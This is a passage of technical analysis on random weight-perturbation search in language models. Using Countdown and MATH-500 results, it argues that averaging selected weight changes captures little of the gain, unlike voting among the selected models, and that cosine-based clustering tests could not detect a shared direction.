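The averaged weights are a better test of whether selection finds a useful linear direction. In the linear regime, the best 50 of 1,000 changes have an average gain of about 2.06σ‖a‖, and averaging their weights keeps all of it. The random parts mostly cancel, so the average change is about seven times shorter and the expected harm from curvature is about 50 times smaller. The averaged model should therefore do at least as well as a typical selected one, but it gained 1.8 points on Countdown and lost 1.3 on MATH-500, while voting among the selected models gained 24.2 and 11.4. Little of the improvement can therefore come from a shared linear direction that works on new questions. The best single change in the Countdown search also supports this, since it gained 11 points on the selection examples but only 2.4 on new ones.

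Dufour and colleagues also report that the selected changes do not cluster, based on cosines between them that average about 6 × 10⁻⁵, close to the value for random pairs. This test couldn't have found a shared linear direction, because selection moves each change only two or three standard deviations along such a direction. In a model with seven billion weights, that would raise the average cosine by about one billionth.

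Individual samples give very little information about which direction is useful. Even averaging all 1,000 random changes, each weighted by its score, gives an estimate whose cosine with the gradient is only about √(N/D) for N samples and D weights, or 0.0014 for a model with 500 million weights. If one records the loss instead of the accuracy and keeps σ small, the spread of the changes in loss across samples gives the length of the gradient, and their mean gives the trace of the Hessian. Finding useful directions requires a gradient, or a subspace small enough for random samples to cover.
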